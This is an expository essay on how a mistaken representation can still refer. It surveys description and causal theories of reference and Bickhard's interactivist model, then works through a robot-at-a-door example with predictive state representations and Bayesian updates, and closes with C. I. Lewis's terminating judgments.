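# Anticipated interaction as a theory of meaning, and how a mistaken representation can still refer

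## Sense, reference and the cases a theory must get right

A theory of reference explains what makes a word, a thought or a stored record stand for one thing in the world rather than another. Philosophers have mostly worked on proper names, since they are the plainest example, but memories, perceptions and the internal states of machines raise the same question. According to one family of theories, what a representation means depends on what its owner expects to happen when she acts. Someone who takes the thing on her desk for a cup expects it to lift easily, to hold coffee and to break if dropped on a stone floor. These expectations can be wrong. If the thing is a stage prop made of solid plaster, she is mistaken about it, and it is not obvious how expectations that are false of the prop could make her thought refer to it.

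The vehicle of a representation is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as a spoken sound, a mark on paper or a pattern of activity in a brain. The referent is the thing in the world that the representation is about, and the sense is how the representation presents that thing. The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished sense from referent in 1892, and the standard illustration is the planet Venus. People called a bright body they saw after sunset Hesperus, or the evening star, and a bright body they saw before sunrise Phosphorus, or the morning star. Both were Venus. If a name contributed only its referent to a sentence, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would be as uninformative as "Hesperus is Hesperus", but astronomers had to discover it by observation. Frege explained this by saying that the two names have the same referent but different senses.

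### What fixes the referent

According to the description theory, a representation refers to whatever object fits its sense. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), a speaker who uses the name N refers to an object x if she thinks of N as the one and only F, and x really is the one and only F. Frege and Bertrand Russell are the classical defenders. Hardly anyone thinks of Aristotle under a single description, though, so later versions use a cluster of them. Saul Kripke, an opponent of the theory, gives the sharpest statement of the cluster version in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures from 1970. On that version, a name refers to the single object that has most of the properties the speaker believes its bearer to have, with the properties suitably weighted. If no single object has most of them, the name does not refer.

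The attraction is that the sense explains both why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is news and how each name refers to Venus. It also accounts for empty names. Astronomers once gave the name "Vulcan" to a planet that they thought was disturbing Mercury's orbit, and "Vulcan does not exist" is meaningful and true because nothing fits the description. A philosopher who takes the meaning of a name to be simply its bearer, as John Stuart Mill did, has to explain that sentence another way. Kripke points out that a description might settle which object a name refers to without giving the name's meaning. Mistaken descriptions test the claim that a description settles the referent.

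The descriptions need not be in words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle's 1983 version includes everything a speaker associates with a name, whether or not she could express it, and the name refers to whatever fits most of it.

On the causal-historical theory, the referent of a name is whatever stands at the origin of its use. Kripke and Keith Donnellan both proposed versions, and Michael Devitt gives a compact one in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998). Someone first dubs an object with a name, either while perceiving it or by describing it. Other people pick up the name in conversation and pass it on. Each later user refers to the object at the start of the chain, and need not know anything that singles it out or remember where she got the name. Kripke's example is a man in the street who has heard of Richard Feynman and can say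 only that he is a physicist or something. That description fits thousands of people, but the man still uses "Feynman" as a name for Feynman. The actual chain determines the referent, whatever the speaker believes about the chain. Someone who picked up "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator still refers to the orator, even if he misremembers getting the name from Jones, who uses it for a German spy.

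Kripke recognized that a causal chain is not enough for reference. A chain may well run from children's use of "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but the children probably do not refer to the saint. And a man who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark has started a new use, so Kripke requires that anyone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. He declined to call the result a theory and said he was offering a better picture. Devitt adds that speakers usually ground a name in its bearer many times, in perceptual encounters long after the dubbing. He needs this to deal with confusions along the chain and to explain how a name can change its referent even though the original dubbing cannot change.

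### Misdescription

The two theories assign the same referent as long as the sense is true of the thing at the origin and of nothing else. They differ on misdescription, where the sense is wrong about the referent but the representation still refers to it. A cluster theorist can accept a few false beliefs about the referent, because the true ones outweigh them, but she cannot allow a referent of which most of the sense is false.

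Donnellan's *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966) describes a party guest who sees an interesting-looking man with a martini glass and asks who the man drinking a martini is. The glass holds water, but the guest has still asked about that man, and someone who knows him can answer. In a second case, the chairman of the local Teetotalers Union asks the same question after hearing that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party. If the report was false, the chairman has asked about nobody. Donnellan calls the chairman's use of the description attributive because it concerns whoever fits the description. He calls the guest's use referential because it serves to draw the audience's attention to a particular man, and anything else that did so would have worked as well.

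Kripke's best-known case doesn't involve perception. Most people who know anything about Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. On the description theory, people who say "Gödel" are then talking about Schmidt, because he is the one who fits the description. Kripke holds that they are talking about Gödel and believe something false about him.

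Kripke also gives real examples. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms. Kripke had heard that the axioms were Richard Dedekind's, but it would be odd to conclude that these people use "Peano" as a name for Dedekind. A name's sense may even fit nobody. According to Kripke, biblical scholars think that Jonah really existed, but not because they believe that a big fish swallowed anyone.

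A description theorist can fall back on a safer description, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the theorem", which fits Gödel even if he did not prove it. Kripke answers that this is circular, because people can attribute the proof to Gödel only if they are already referring to him. Safer descriptions seem to work better for things in plain view. "The morning star" misdescribes Venus, which is not a star, and Kripke concedes in a footnote that when the speaker has a more cautious description available, the cautious one really fixes the reference. "The bright thing over there" would serve for Venus, and "that man" for the guest with the water. But "there" and "that" pick out an object only for someone who is looking at it or pointing to it, so these descriptions depend on the kind of causal link that the rival theory uses to explain reference.

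How much the Gödel story shows is open to dispute, because it rests on a judgement about an invented situation. Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, discusses a challenge from Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich, who argue that speakers in Hong Kong take "Gödel" in the story to refer to Schmidt. Stanley also describes the story as one of many examples that Kripke brought against the description theory, which seems the right way to weigh it. A finding about Gödel doesn't affect the case of the man who has vaguely heard of Feynman, but it does make it unwise to require every theory to reproduce the judgement that "Gödel" does not refer to Schmidt.

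### What a speaker refers to and what the words refer to

Donnellan's party example has another limit, which a case from Kripke shows. Two men see Smith at a distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other says that he is raking the leaves. In some sense the two are talking about Smith, but nobody would conclude that "Jones" has become a name for Smith.

Kripke (1977), in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, built on this to answer Donnellan. The semantic referent is what the words stand for, which is the bearer of a name or the one thing that satisfies a description. The University of Notre Dame's *Kripke on Donnellan* defines the speaker's referent as the object that the speaker wants to talk about on that occasion and believes meets the conditions for being the semantic referent. The two are usually the same object, but not at the party. The guest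 is talking about the man with the water, while the words "the man drinking a martini" stand for whoever is drinking one, or for nobody. So the case shows that a person can talk about a thing using a description that is false of it, but not that the description itself denotes the thing. Kripke thinks that Russell's theory of descriptions can accommodate this without any change.

This limit does not apply to the Gödel case, which concerns the referent of the name itself. Kripke allows that a speaker who says "Gödel" while thinking mainly of whoever proved the theorem refers in some sense to Schmidt, just as the two men refer to Smith. But he denies that "Gödel" is ever a name for Schmidt. Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, does not accept the distinction, calling it "alleged" and describing himself as a non-believer.

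A theory of thought and perception is concerned mainly with speaker's reference, which Kripke defines in terms of an object that the speaker wants to talk about. The guest's thought must therefore be about the man with the water before she chooses any words, even though she falsely believes that he is drinking a martini. Kripke's definition does not explain what connects her thought to him.

### Four outcomes

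Donnellan varies another of his examples in a way that helps sort the possibilities. A speaker thinks she sees a man walking in the distance and asks whether the man carrying a walking stick is the professor of history. If there is a man there with a stick, she has asked about him, and she has still asked about him if he is carrying an umbrella instead. If the figure is a rock, Donnellan thinks she has referred to the rock, although her question no longer has a straightforward answer. If there is nothing there but a trick of the light, he suggests that she may have failed to refer.

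We should also consider a version in which the man in view has an umbrella and a second man, whom the speaker cannot see, has a walking stick. The table shows what each theory implies in its simplest form. We take the sense to be just "the man carrying a walking stick", without "over there".

| Outcome | Example | Referent, if it is whatever fits the sense | Referent, if it is whatever stands at the origin |
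|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reference: accurate sense, right referent | The man in view has a stick | The man in view | The man in view |
| Misdescription: mistaken sense, right referent | The man in view has an umbrella, and nobody has a stick | None | The man in view |
| Wrong fit: the sense fits the wrong object | The man in view has an umbrella, and a man out of view has a stick | The man out of view | The man in view |
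| No referent | A trick of the light, and nobody has a stick | None | None, provided that the light does not count as an origin |

Gödel and Schmidt are a case of wrong fit. If the reference stays with the man in view, one could call wrong fit a misdescription in which something else fits the description better. It needs its own row, though, because a theory can get misdescription right and still fail on wrong fit. On one possible theory, for example, the referent is whatever fits the sense best, even if it fits badly. That gives the right answer when the man with the umbrella is the only candidate, but the wrong one when there is also a man with a stick behind the hedge, because he fits the sense better.

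The last row is awkward for causal theorists. Something caused the speaker's impression, and if any cause counted as the referent, she would have referred to a patch of light and could hardly ever fail to refer. The rock case is close to the line between referring and failing to refer. Donnellan's test is whether there is anything of which one could say "that is what he was referring to". This sorts his own examples sensibly, but it uses the notion of referring, which a theory of reference has to explain.

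### The proposal

An anticipation is a readiness for particular outcomes if one takes a particular action in the present situation. On the theory of anticipated interaction, of which Mark Bickhard's interactivist model is a leading example, the sense of a representation consists of the anticipations attached to its vehicle. To represent the thing on the desk as a cup is to be ready for it to rise easily when one lifts it, to hold coffee when one pours and to break when one drops it. These anticipations determine how the representation presents its object, and so what would count as being wrong about it. A separate claim is that anticipations also fix the referent, so that the representation is about whatever would fulfil them. A philosopher can accept the claim about sense without this one, and hold that something else, perhaps a causal link, ties the representation to its object. The claim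 about the referent has the form of Frege and Russell's description theory, with anticipations in place of descriptions.

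## How an anticipated interaction can carry content

The claim about sense has a forerunner in pragmatism, the school of philosophy founded by Charles Sanders Peirce. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce wrote that we make a concept clear by listing the effects of conceivable practical importance that we take its object to have, and that "our conception of these effects is the whole of our conception of the object". According to *Semiosis and the Proof of Pragmaticism* (2023), this was his third grade of clearness, above familiarity with a concept and the ability to define it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, someone who thinks that vinegar is acetic acid should expect litmus paper to turn red if she dips it in. In 1878 Peirce thought the question of whether a diamond that nobody ever rubs is really hard was merely verbal. By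 1905 he thought this a serious mistake, because the diamond is hard if it would resist scratching, whether or not anyone tries. The expectations are therefore conditional, and they can be true or false of a thing that nobody tests. Peirce's rule explains what a conception of an object consists of, but not how the conception comes to have that object.

Interactivism, a model developed by Mark Bickhard of Lehigh University, is meant to explain how an organism with no concepts could have expectations that are true or false. By contrast, someone who dips litmus paper into vinegar already has concepts of both.

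### From an end state to an anticipation

In *Interactivism*, Bickhard begins with the problem of choosing what to do. A bacterium keeps swimming if it is moving up a sugar gradient and tumbles briefly if it is moving down. The condition triggers the response, so the bacterium has nothing to choose between. A frog, however, may have two flies and a worm within reach while a hawk's shadow passes overhead. It can flick its tongue in several directions or jump into the water, and to select one of these actions it needs some continually updated record of what it can do. Bickhard thinks representation begins with this record.

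The record depends on earlier interactions. Suppose part of the frog interacts with its surroundings and can end up in one of two internal states, A or B. The result depends partly on how the frog works and partly on the environment, so the end state sorts environments into two types, those that lead to A and those that lead to B. The frog might move and its surroundings respond, or the interaction might be purely passive, like an eye's response to light. Bickhard treats passive interaction as a limiting case in which the frog produces no output.

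State A distinguishes some environments from others but doesn't describe them. It may occur mostly when there is a fly in a certain position, but the frog can't learn about flies or positions from A alone. A can still be useful, because the frog may have evolved or learned to connect it with a particular flick of the tongue. Whenever the frog is in A, that flick is then available, with eating as the anticipated outcome. Bickhard calls this connection an indication of a possible interaction. Unlike state A on its own, this anticipation can be false. The frog is in effect treating its present environment as one where that flick leads to eating, which is wrong if a pebble put the frog into A.

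The flick succeeds only if the environment has certain properties, for example something edible in the right place and nothing in the way. These are the presuppositions of the anticipation, and the frog does not need to represent any of them separately. Bickhard calls them implicit content. They have no definite limit, because one can always think of another condition that would have spoiled the flick. The frame problems of artificial intelligence concern how a reasoning program can take account of everything relevant to an action. Bickhard's *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation* traces them largely to attempts to write such presuppositions down.

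If the frog flicks its tongue and ends up in a state other than the anticipated one, at least one presupposition was false. The failure also occurs inside the frog and can affect what the frog does next. Bickhard calls the sorting of environments "contact" and the presuppositions "content". "Contact" in this sense is only a link to an environment of a certain type, which is weaker than a causal link to one particular object.

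A ball that rolls left when it could have rolled right has not made a mistake, so ending in one state rather than another is not enough for error. Bickhard's *The Interactivist Model* (2009) uses biological function to explain why a failed anticipation is an error. A candle flame helps to keep itself going because its heat vaporizes more wax and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen. A bacterium can keep itself going in more circumstances because it changes what it does as conditions change. Whatever helps such a system persist serves a function for it. Anticipations have the function of guiding the choice of action, and a false one tends to guide it badly.

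Machines fit this part of the account less well. Vehkavaara (2003), in *Natural self-interest, interactive representation, and the emergence of objects and Umwelt*, notes that a thermostat has a sensor with two end states that lead to different actions. But its goal belongs to the people who want a warm room, and a thermostat that never worked would last as long as one that did. He still counts it as a system that forms representations, though its standard of success comes from those people. The same is true of most robots, so a robot can illustrate how anticipations work even if its errors are errors only by its owner's standards.

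### A robot at a door

A delivery robot comes to a door that must be pulled open. Scanning the door puts the robot in state D, as scanning most doors does. State D makes a pushing routine available, and the robot's design links this routine to another internal state, O. The routine ends in O if the arm reaches full extension while the reading on its force sensor stays low. An anticipation could also allow for several outcomes with different probabilities, but one is enough to show the structure.

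The robot anticipates that the pushing routine will end in O, and this anticipation includes nothing about doors, hinges or directions. It does presuppose that the door swings away from the robot and is unlocked, that no heavy furniture stands behind it, and that the floor gives the wheels enough grip. An engineer could extend this list indefinitely, but none of these conditions is stored in the robot's memory. In this case, the first condition is false.

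The robot pushes, the force reading climbs, and the routine ends in a different state, S. The robot can detect that it is in S and not in O, but it can't yet detect what was wrong, because a bolt or a filing cabinet behind the door would also have led to S. It needs other interactions to narrow this down. If it now tries a pulling routine and the routine ends as anticipated, it can rule out the bolt and the cabinet. If the robot can learn, it might divide D into two states, one of which occurs when hinge pins are visible, and attach the pulling routine to that one. Its new anticipations would be right about more doors, although it would still have no description of a hinge.

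The robot can be wrong without noticing in two ways. In the simpler case, it never pushes, but its anticipation is still false, just as the diamond is still hard if nobody rubs it. Bickhard distinguishes an anticipation that is false from one that the organism has also found to be false, and only the second requires the organism to act.

The other case is more awkward for the theory. Suppose the robot's elbow joint slips, so that the arm extends fully and the force stays low while the door remains shut. The routine ends in O. An onlooker would say the robot is wrong about the door, but the outcome it anticipated has occurred. The mistake comes out only because O makes another interaction available, driving forward, which ends in a collision. A single anticipation thus presupposes rather little about the door, but a series of connected ones presupposes more, since fewer environments would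 let all of them succeed.

### How a web of anticipations can represent a lasting object

Bickhard relies on connections between anticipations to get from isolated ones to something like the representation of a thing. Anticipations can branch, as when the frog has several targets, and they can form chains in which one interaction makes the next one possible. Bickhard's example is getting a drink from the refrigerator, which he can do only after opening its door. The links in a chain are conditional, and they exist even when nothing is activating them. A frog with no fly in view is still organized so that a fly would make a tongue flick available. In a complex animal, the anticipations form a large web that constantly changes as the animal acts and its surroundings change.

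Some parts of the web change much less. Bickhard's example is a child's toy block, which he takes from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget and restates in his own terms. The child can look at the block from various sides, turn it over, chew it, drop it or throw it. Each of these interactions leads back to the others. If she can see the front, she can turn the block round to see the back, and turn it again to return to the front. This group of anticipations survives many events. If the child leaves the room or puts the block in the toy box, she can still do everything she could do with it before, once she goes back or opens the lid. The group does not survive if the block is burned or crushed. In *Interaction and Representation* (1999), Bickhard says that an object representation in its most primitive form is just such a group of anticipations, all reachable from one another and stable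 under many changes.

The proposal explains several things that a single end state could not. A patch of sunlight on the carpet may look as solid as a block, but it has no back, and the child cannot pick it up or turn it around. If she has learned how it behaves, her anticipations about it do not form a group of the right kind. The proposal also explains how she can be ready for a side of the block that she can't see, or for a block in another room. It allows for partial error too. A child who mistakes a wooden block for a foam one is wrong about what will happen when she squeezes it, but she is right that she can turn it over and find it again in the box.

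Like the cluster theory of names, the proposal tolerates a few errors. But Bickhard does not claim that the representation refers to whatever fulfils most of the anticipations, and he presents the account of the block as an outline that he will not defend at length. The outline supports the claim that anticipations can present something as a lasting, movable thing with hidden sides. That claim is about sense, and it leaves open which block, if any, the child has in mind.

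### Why Bickhard rejects encodings

A more familiar view is that an internal state represents whatever causes it or regularly occurs with it. On this view, the frog's state A represents flies because flies cause it. Bickhard calls the assumption that all representation works this way "encodingism", and much of his case for anticipation consists of arguments against it.

Bickhard starts from ordinary codes. In Morse code three dots stand for the letter "s", which is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters. The code works only for people who already know the dots, the letter and their pairing. The same is true of natural correlations. The rate at which a detector in a mine registers neutrinos carries information about nuclear fusion in the sun, but only a physicist who already knows about neutrinos, fusion and the relation between them can use that rate to represent fusion.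 A code therefore gets its content from representations that its users already have. If every representation were a code, there would be no source for that content.

The second argument is that there are too many causes. When someone looks at a table, her brain activity corresponds to the table, but also to the chemistry of her retina, the light in front of her eyes, the table as it was a minute ago, the making of the table and the sunlight that fed the tree. Correspondence alone does not determine which of these the activity represents, and Bickhard thinks the organism could pick one out only if it could already represent them.

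A third difficulty is error. If a correspondence is what makes a state a representation, then the representation is correct whenever the correspondence exists, and there is no representation when it doesn't, so no representation could be false. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who developed a version of the causal view, tried to explain how error is possible. When someone mistakes a horse for a cow on a dark night, Fodor counts this as an error because horses would not set off her cow representation unless cows did, whereas cows would set it off even if horses never did. In reply, Bickhard describes a poison that mimics a neurotransmitter, a molecule with which nerve cells signal to one another. The poison can dock on a cell's receptor only because the transmitter can, and the transmitter does not depend on the poison in the same way. The cell malfunctions, but it doesn't misrepresent anything.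 This shows at most that one-way dependence is not sufficient for representation, and Bickhard acknowledges that Fodor's theory has other conditions.

Bickhard's most ambitious argument would apply even if Fodor had succeeded. An observer who knew about the cows, the horses and the dependence between them could work out that someone had made a mistake. But the person who mistakes the horse for a cow can't check what would have happened if there had been no cows. Ruth Millikan explains content by evolutionary history, so that the frog's state is supposed to represent flies because of what such states did for earlier frogs. The frog can't consult that history when a pebble sets the state off. Bickhard concludes that these theories explain error only from an outside observer's standpoint and leave out representation for the system itself. He argues that a state can be right for a system only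 if it can also be wrong for that system, and that a state that can be neither represents nothing for it.

The demand recalls the old sceptical argument that you cannot find out whether your representations are true, because you would have to step outside yourself and compare them with the world. Bickhard answers that the argument must be flawed, because animals do learn from their errors, and they could not if they were unable to register them. Anticipation explains how they detect errors. The robot compares its current state with the state it anticipated. Both are inside the robot, so it does not need to compare its representation with the door.

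This is a good explanation of how a system can notice that something has gone wrong, but it is less clear that it rules out the rival theories. A follower of Millikan can say that a frog with a pebble in its mouth registers the failure without knowing anything about its ancestors. On her account, the frog can detect from the failure that there was an error, while evolutionary history determines what the error was. Interactivism involves a similar division. Bickhard says that the content of an anticipation consists of its presuppositions about the environment, but when he argues that content is accessible to the system, he appeals to the system's internal readiness for the interaction. The robot has access to O and S, but not to the fact that it was presupposing hinges on the far side. If a presupposition can be part of the content without being accessible, then an evolutionary history or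 a causal link could also contribute to what a state is about. So the argument gives good reason to think that a system that represents must be sensitive to some of its own failures, but not that it must have access to everything that determines content.

Bickhard allows that states of the frog correlate regularly with flies, but he gives these correlations a different role, which is to set up the right anticipations at the right time. He says the same of neural networks that only classify their inputs. He accepts that the frog therefore represents the possibility of flicking its tongue and eating, not flies.

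### Whether anticipating an outcome already requires representing it

The robot anticipates an outcome that has not happened yet and may never happen. To do so, it would seem to need a representation of that outcome, in which case Bickhard has explained representation by means of representation. He agrees that this objection would be fatal if the outcomes were external ones, such as an open door.

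His reply in *Interaction and Representation* is that the anticipated outcomes are internal states of the system. The argument has five steps.

1. The system can have a pointer to one of its own possible states without representing that state.
2. Other pointers can link the state to the interactions that might lead to it.
3. The system can choose an interaction on the basis of these links, and the choice does not require any representation either.
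4. Whether the anticipation was right depends only on whether the system then enters the state.
5. Entering it or failing to enter it is a fact about how the system is working, and this fact can affect what the system does next.

In computing, a pointer is a stored address that leads a program to another part of itself. When the robot follows the pointer from D, its pushing routine runs, much as pressing a switch turns on the lamp wired to it. We can explain this without saying that the switch represents the lamp, and no one has to interpret the pointer. One could object that an address already stands for the thing at that address, but it does so only in this undemanding sense.

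The reply therefore avoids the circle, but it has the weakness that the slipping elbow has already shown. Because the outcome has to be internal, the anticipation comes true whenever the system enters the right state, whatever the cause. Only the presuppositions, meaning whatever has to be true outside for the interaction to end in that state, connect the anticipation to the environment. The robot could reach that state with an open door, a paper door or, if its elbow slips, no change to the door at all. It can exclude some of these cases by making further anticipations, but each of those also concerns its own states.

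### Error without an object

Vehkavaara accepts most of this model and argues from it that a representation of the minimal kind can be in error, and that the system can even detect the error, without the representation having any object. This conclusion is a problem for a theory of reference.

Vehkavaara's main example is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. While the concentration of nutrients rises along its path, the receptors on its surface stay saturated, its flagella turn counterclockwise, and it swims in a straight line. When the concentration falls, the receptors empty, the flagella turn clockwise, and it tumbles. If saccharin molecules block the receptors, the bacterium keeps swimming straight as if glucose were increasing ahead, even though it is starving. In a starving cell, according to Vehkavaara, an enzyme that normally starts the breakdown of glucose begins to turn the cell's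 main energy carrier into another molecule, which obstructs the use of energy and stops the futile swimming. One part of the bacterium has in effect detected and compensated for an error in another part. Vehkavaara calls his account of how this mechanism evolved somewhat speculative, but his argument requires only that such a mechanism be possible.

A biologist can say that the bacterium mistook saccharin for glucose, but glucose and saccharin are the biologist's categories. On the minimal model, the bacterium distinguishes only two types of environment, one for swimming and one for tumbling, and has no use for dividing the environment into things. (Vehkavaara allows that real bacteria may turn out to be more complicated.) So the bacterium makes an error, but in its own terms the error isn't about anything.

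Bickhard can reply that even a minimal anticipation is about the present environment. In *Interactivism* he describes it as a predication that this is one of the situations in which the interaction will succeed. The bacterium is wrong about where it is, much as someone can be wrong in saying "it's safe here" without having any particular object in mind. Bickhard can also reply that objects come in at the level of the toy block. Vehkavaara agrees and bases his own account on Bickhard's. In his view, a system first has objects when it can detect what stays constant in its web of anticipations as it updates them.

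So the two authors hardly disagree about the bacterium. But the "objects" in the second reply are constancies internal to the system, even though the system arrives at them by interacting with its surroundings. Vehkavaara compares them to what Peirce called the immediate object of a sign, the object as the sign presents it. Peirce distinguished this from the dynamic object, the real thing that helps to bring the sign about. The immediate object belongs with sense and the dynamic object with the referent. A stable group of anticipations gives the child an immediate object, but we still need to know what relates it to one wooden block in the world, particularly when some of the anticipations are false of that block.

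Bickhard comes closest to addressing how a mistaken representation can still refer when he discusses Robert Cummins, who separates the target of a representation from the content that a system applies to it. For Cummins, an error occurs when a system applies content to a target of which it is false. Bickhard thinks this strategy is roughly right and corresponds to his own distinction between contact and content. But contact in his sense only sorts environments into types, and a target has to be more specific than a type.

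Suppose the robot faces two doors. The left one opens only towards the robot, and the right one swings away from it. The robot pushes the left door, which does not open. If the robot's anticipation were about whatever would fulfil it, it would be about the right door, and the robot would have made no mistake. This is the same wrong result as in the case of the man with the umbrella, where the description fits somebody out of view. Bickhard avoids it because he holds that an interactive representation does not uniquely specify what it represents, which he counts as a strength. Saying that the anticipation is about the present environment does not help, because that environment contains both doors. State D and the anticipation of O would have been the same at either door, and the robot was wrong about the left one because its arm was pressing against it.

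## Anticipations written as predictions of tests

The robot at the door anticipated a single outcome from pushing. In a real building it would do better to assign probabilities to several outcomes, because a push can fail even at a door that swings the right way. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how machines learn from the results of their actions, offers an exact way to write such anticipations down. Littman, Sutton and Singh, in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), proposed that a machine could keep track of its situation entirely through predictions of what it would observe if it took various actions. They call such a set of predictions a predictive state representation.

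The predictions concern tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "push, and the door opens" or "push, the door stays shut, pull, and the door opens". A history is a sequence of the same kind that has already happened. The prediction p(t | h) is the probability that all the observations in test t will occur, in order, if the machine takes the actions in t after history h. One can calculate it from the probabilities of whole sequences:

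p(t | h) = p(ht) / p(h)

Here ht is the history h followed by the test t. Each probability is conditional on the actions, so the robot has a prediction even for a push it never makes. The observations are the robot's own readings, so "the door opens" is shorthand for "the arm completes its movement against little resistance."

### A door in numbers

Suppose doors come in two types. A push-door opens with probability 0.9 when the robot pushes and 0.1 when it pulls, and for a pull-door these probabilities are reversed. After scanning a door, the robot estimates a 0.95 probability that it is a push-door. The robot should then expect a push to open the door with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

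The robot pushes and the door stays shut. To update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, we multiply each door type's old probability by the probability that a push fails on that type, which gives 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for a push-door and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for a pull-door. We then divide both by their total, 0.14, so that they add up to one. The probability of a push-door is now about 0.68, and the robot should expect another push to work with probability 0.64. If that push also fails, the probability of a push-door drops to 0.19, and the probability that a third push will work drops to about 0.25.

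The robot should therefore push again after one failed push, since a pull would then work with probability only 0.36, but it should pull after a second. It started with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a push-door, and each failed push divides those odds by nine.

The calculation assumes that the door's type is fixed, that the door closes between tries, and that, for a door of a given type, one failure does not make the next more likely. A bolt would violate the last assumption, because a bolted push-door fails every time.

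### Doing without the types

The calculation used the categories push-door and pull-door, which Bickhard's model doesn't give the robot. Littman and colleagues show that the same predictions are possible without these categories.

A table of predictions can have a row for every possible history and a column for every possible test, with p(t | h) in each cell. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, call this the system-dynamics matrix. The full table is infinite, but a corner of it shows the pattern.

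| History | Push: opens | Pull: opens | Push: stays shut, then push: opens | Push: stays shut, then pull: opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tries yet | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| One failed push | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Two failed pushes | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

Each figure in the last column is 0.91 times the "pull: opens" figure minus 0.09 times the "push: opens" figure. These weights are the same in every row, including those not shown. Every other column is also a weighted sum of these two, with different weights for each test. The rank of a table is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums can produce all the others, so this table has rank two. "Push: opens" and "pull: opens" are its core tests. The robot can calculate its prediction for any test, however long, from its predictions for these two.

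An infinite table can have a finite rank because its rows are not independent. A robot certain it faced a push-door would have one row of predictions, and a robot certain it faced a pull-door would have another. Every row in the table is an average of those two, weighted by the probabilities of the two types, so the table's rank is at most two. Singh and colleagues prove more generally that a system with k hidden states has a table of rank at most k. Littman and colleagues give a procedure for finding core tests when the hidden states are known. It starts with one-step tests and keeps a test only if its column is not a weighted sum of the columns already kept. It then adds a step to the front of each kept test and checks the longer tests in the same way, stopping when none of them qualifies.

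The robot also needs to update its core predictions after it takes an action a and makes an observation o. For any core test q,

p(q | hao) = p(aoq | h) / p(ao | h)

Both probabilities on the right are predictions of tests, so the robot can calculate them from its core predictions and follow Bayes' rule without assigning a probability to any type of door. Before the first push, "push: stays shut, then push: opens" had a probability of 0.09 and "push: stays shut" had a probability of 0.14. Their ratio is 0.64, the same answer as before. For the next failure, the calculation is 0.09 / 0.36, which gives 0.25.

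The robot could not do this by remembering just its last few tries. Littman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that has five positions in a row and two actions. "Float" moves the system one place left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the far right. The machine observes a 1 if it resets the system when the system is already at the far right, and a 0 otherwise. The probability that a reset will produce a 1 is 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. A machine that remembers only the last ten steps can't distinguish eleven floats from thirteen, although the correct probabilities differ. Five core predictions are enough to always give the correct probability if the machine combines them as weighted sums, and two are enough if it can combine them in other ways.

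One of the weights above was negative, which the probability of being in a hidden state can never be. According to Singh and colleagues, allowing negative weights lets predictive state representations describe some systems that no model with finitely many hidden states can, including one of rank three. *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* (2022) accordingly treats predictive state representations as the broader class of models.

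This makes part of Bickhard's proposal exact. A machine's knowledge of its situation can consist entirely of anticipations of its own future readings, and a few of these can imply infinitely many others. Littman and colleagues go further and hold that anyone who knew the outcome of every possible test would know everything about the system, which is close to Peirce's rule for making a concept clear. For Singh and colleagues, the claim is true almost by definition, because they identify the system with the table, so two environments that agree on every test would count as one system.

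The weights 0.91 and −0.09 come from the assumption that there are two types of door, which open with the stated probabilities. A robot without a designer to supply the weights would have to learn them from experience. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) separates this task into the discovery problem of finding core tests and the learning problem of estimating the weights and the starting predictions. Whether the weights are supplied or learned, they contain the robot's assumptions about doors, and the robot may have no prediction that corresponds to those assumptions.

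### Which door the robot pushed

The update from 0.86 to 0.64 to 0.25 is right only if both pushes were at the same door. Suppose the robot's wheels slipped after the first push, so that it pushed the left door once and the right door once. If the types of the two doors are unrelated, a failure at the left door is no reason to expect less from the right one. The robot should then have expected its second push to work with probability 0.86, not 0.64, and after that push failed, it should have expected another try at the right door to work with probability 0.64, not 0.25. The robot did the arithmetic correctly, but the history is the same in both cases, a failed push followed by another failed push.

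An engineer could allow for this by also assigning a probability to two pushes being at the same door. If the robot thinks it equally likely that its second push will be at the same door or at a different one, it should expect the push to work with probability 0.75. If the push fails, the probability that it was the same door rises from 0.5 to about 0.72. So outcomes can be evidence about whether two pushes were at the same door, but only because the engineer has already built the distinction between one door and two into the model.

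The engineer could instead include movement in the tests, for example "drive a metre to the left, push, and the door opens". The table would then describe the corridor. A failed push could lower the prediction for pushing again after driving away and back, without changing the prediction for the other end of the corridor. This resembles the group of anticipations that Bickhard attributes to a child with a toy block. The robot would still make mistakes if its wheels slipped without its readings showing it. The update applies a failure to whatever the next test will be about, and the robot's circumstances determine whether that is the door that failed.

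### Lewis's conditionals

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis had proposed something very similar decades earlier, as an account of what statements about physical things mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* sets out the version in his 1946 book. Its basic unit is what Lewis called a terminating judgment, which has the form "given S, if A, then E", where S is a sensory cue, A is an action, and E is an experience that would follow. For example, if I seem to see a doorknob and seem to reach out and grasp it, I will seem to feel something hard and round. Lewis used "seem" because he wanted all three parts to be experiences a person could be certain about. A single failure refutes such a judgment, but no number of successes proves it, because it is a general claim about what follows whenever one acts that way.

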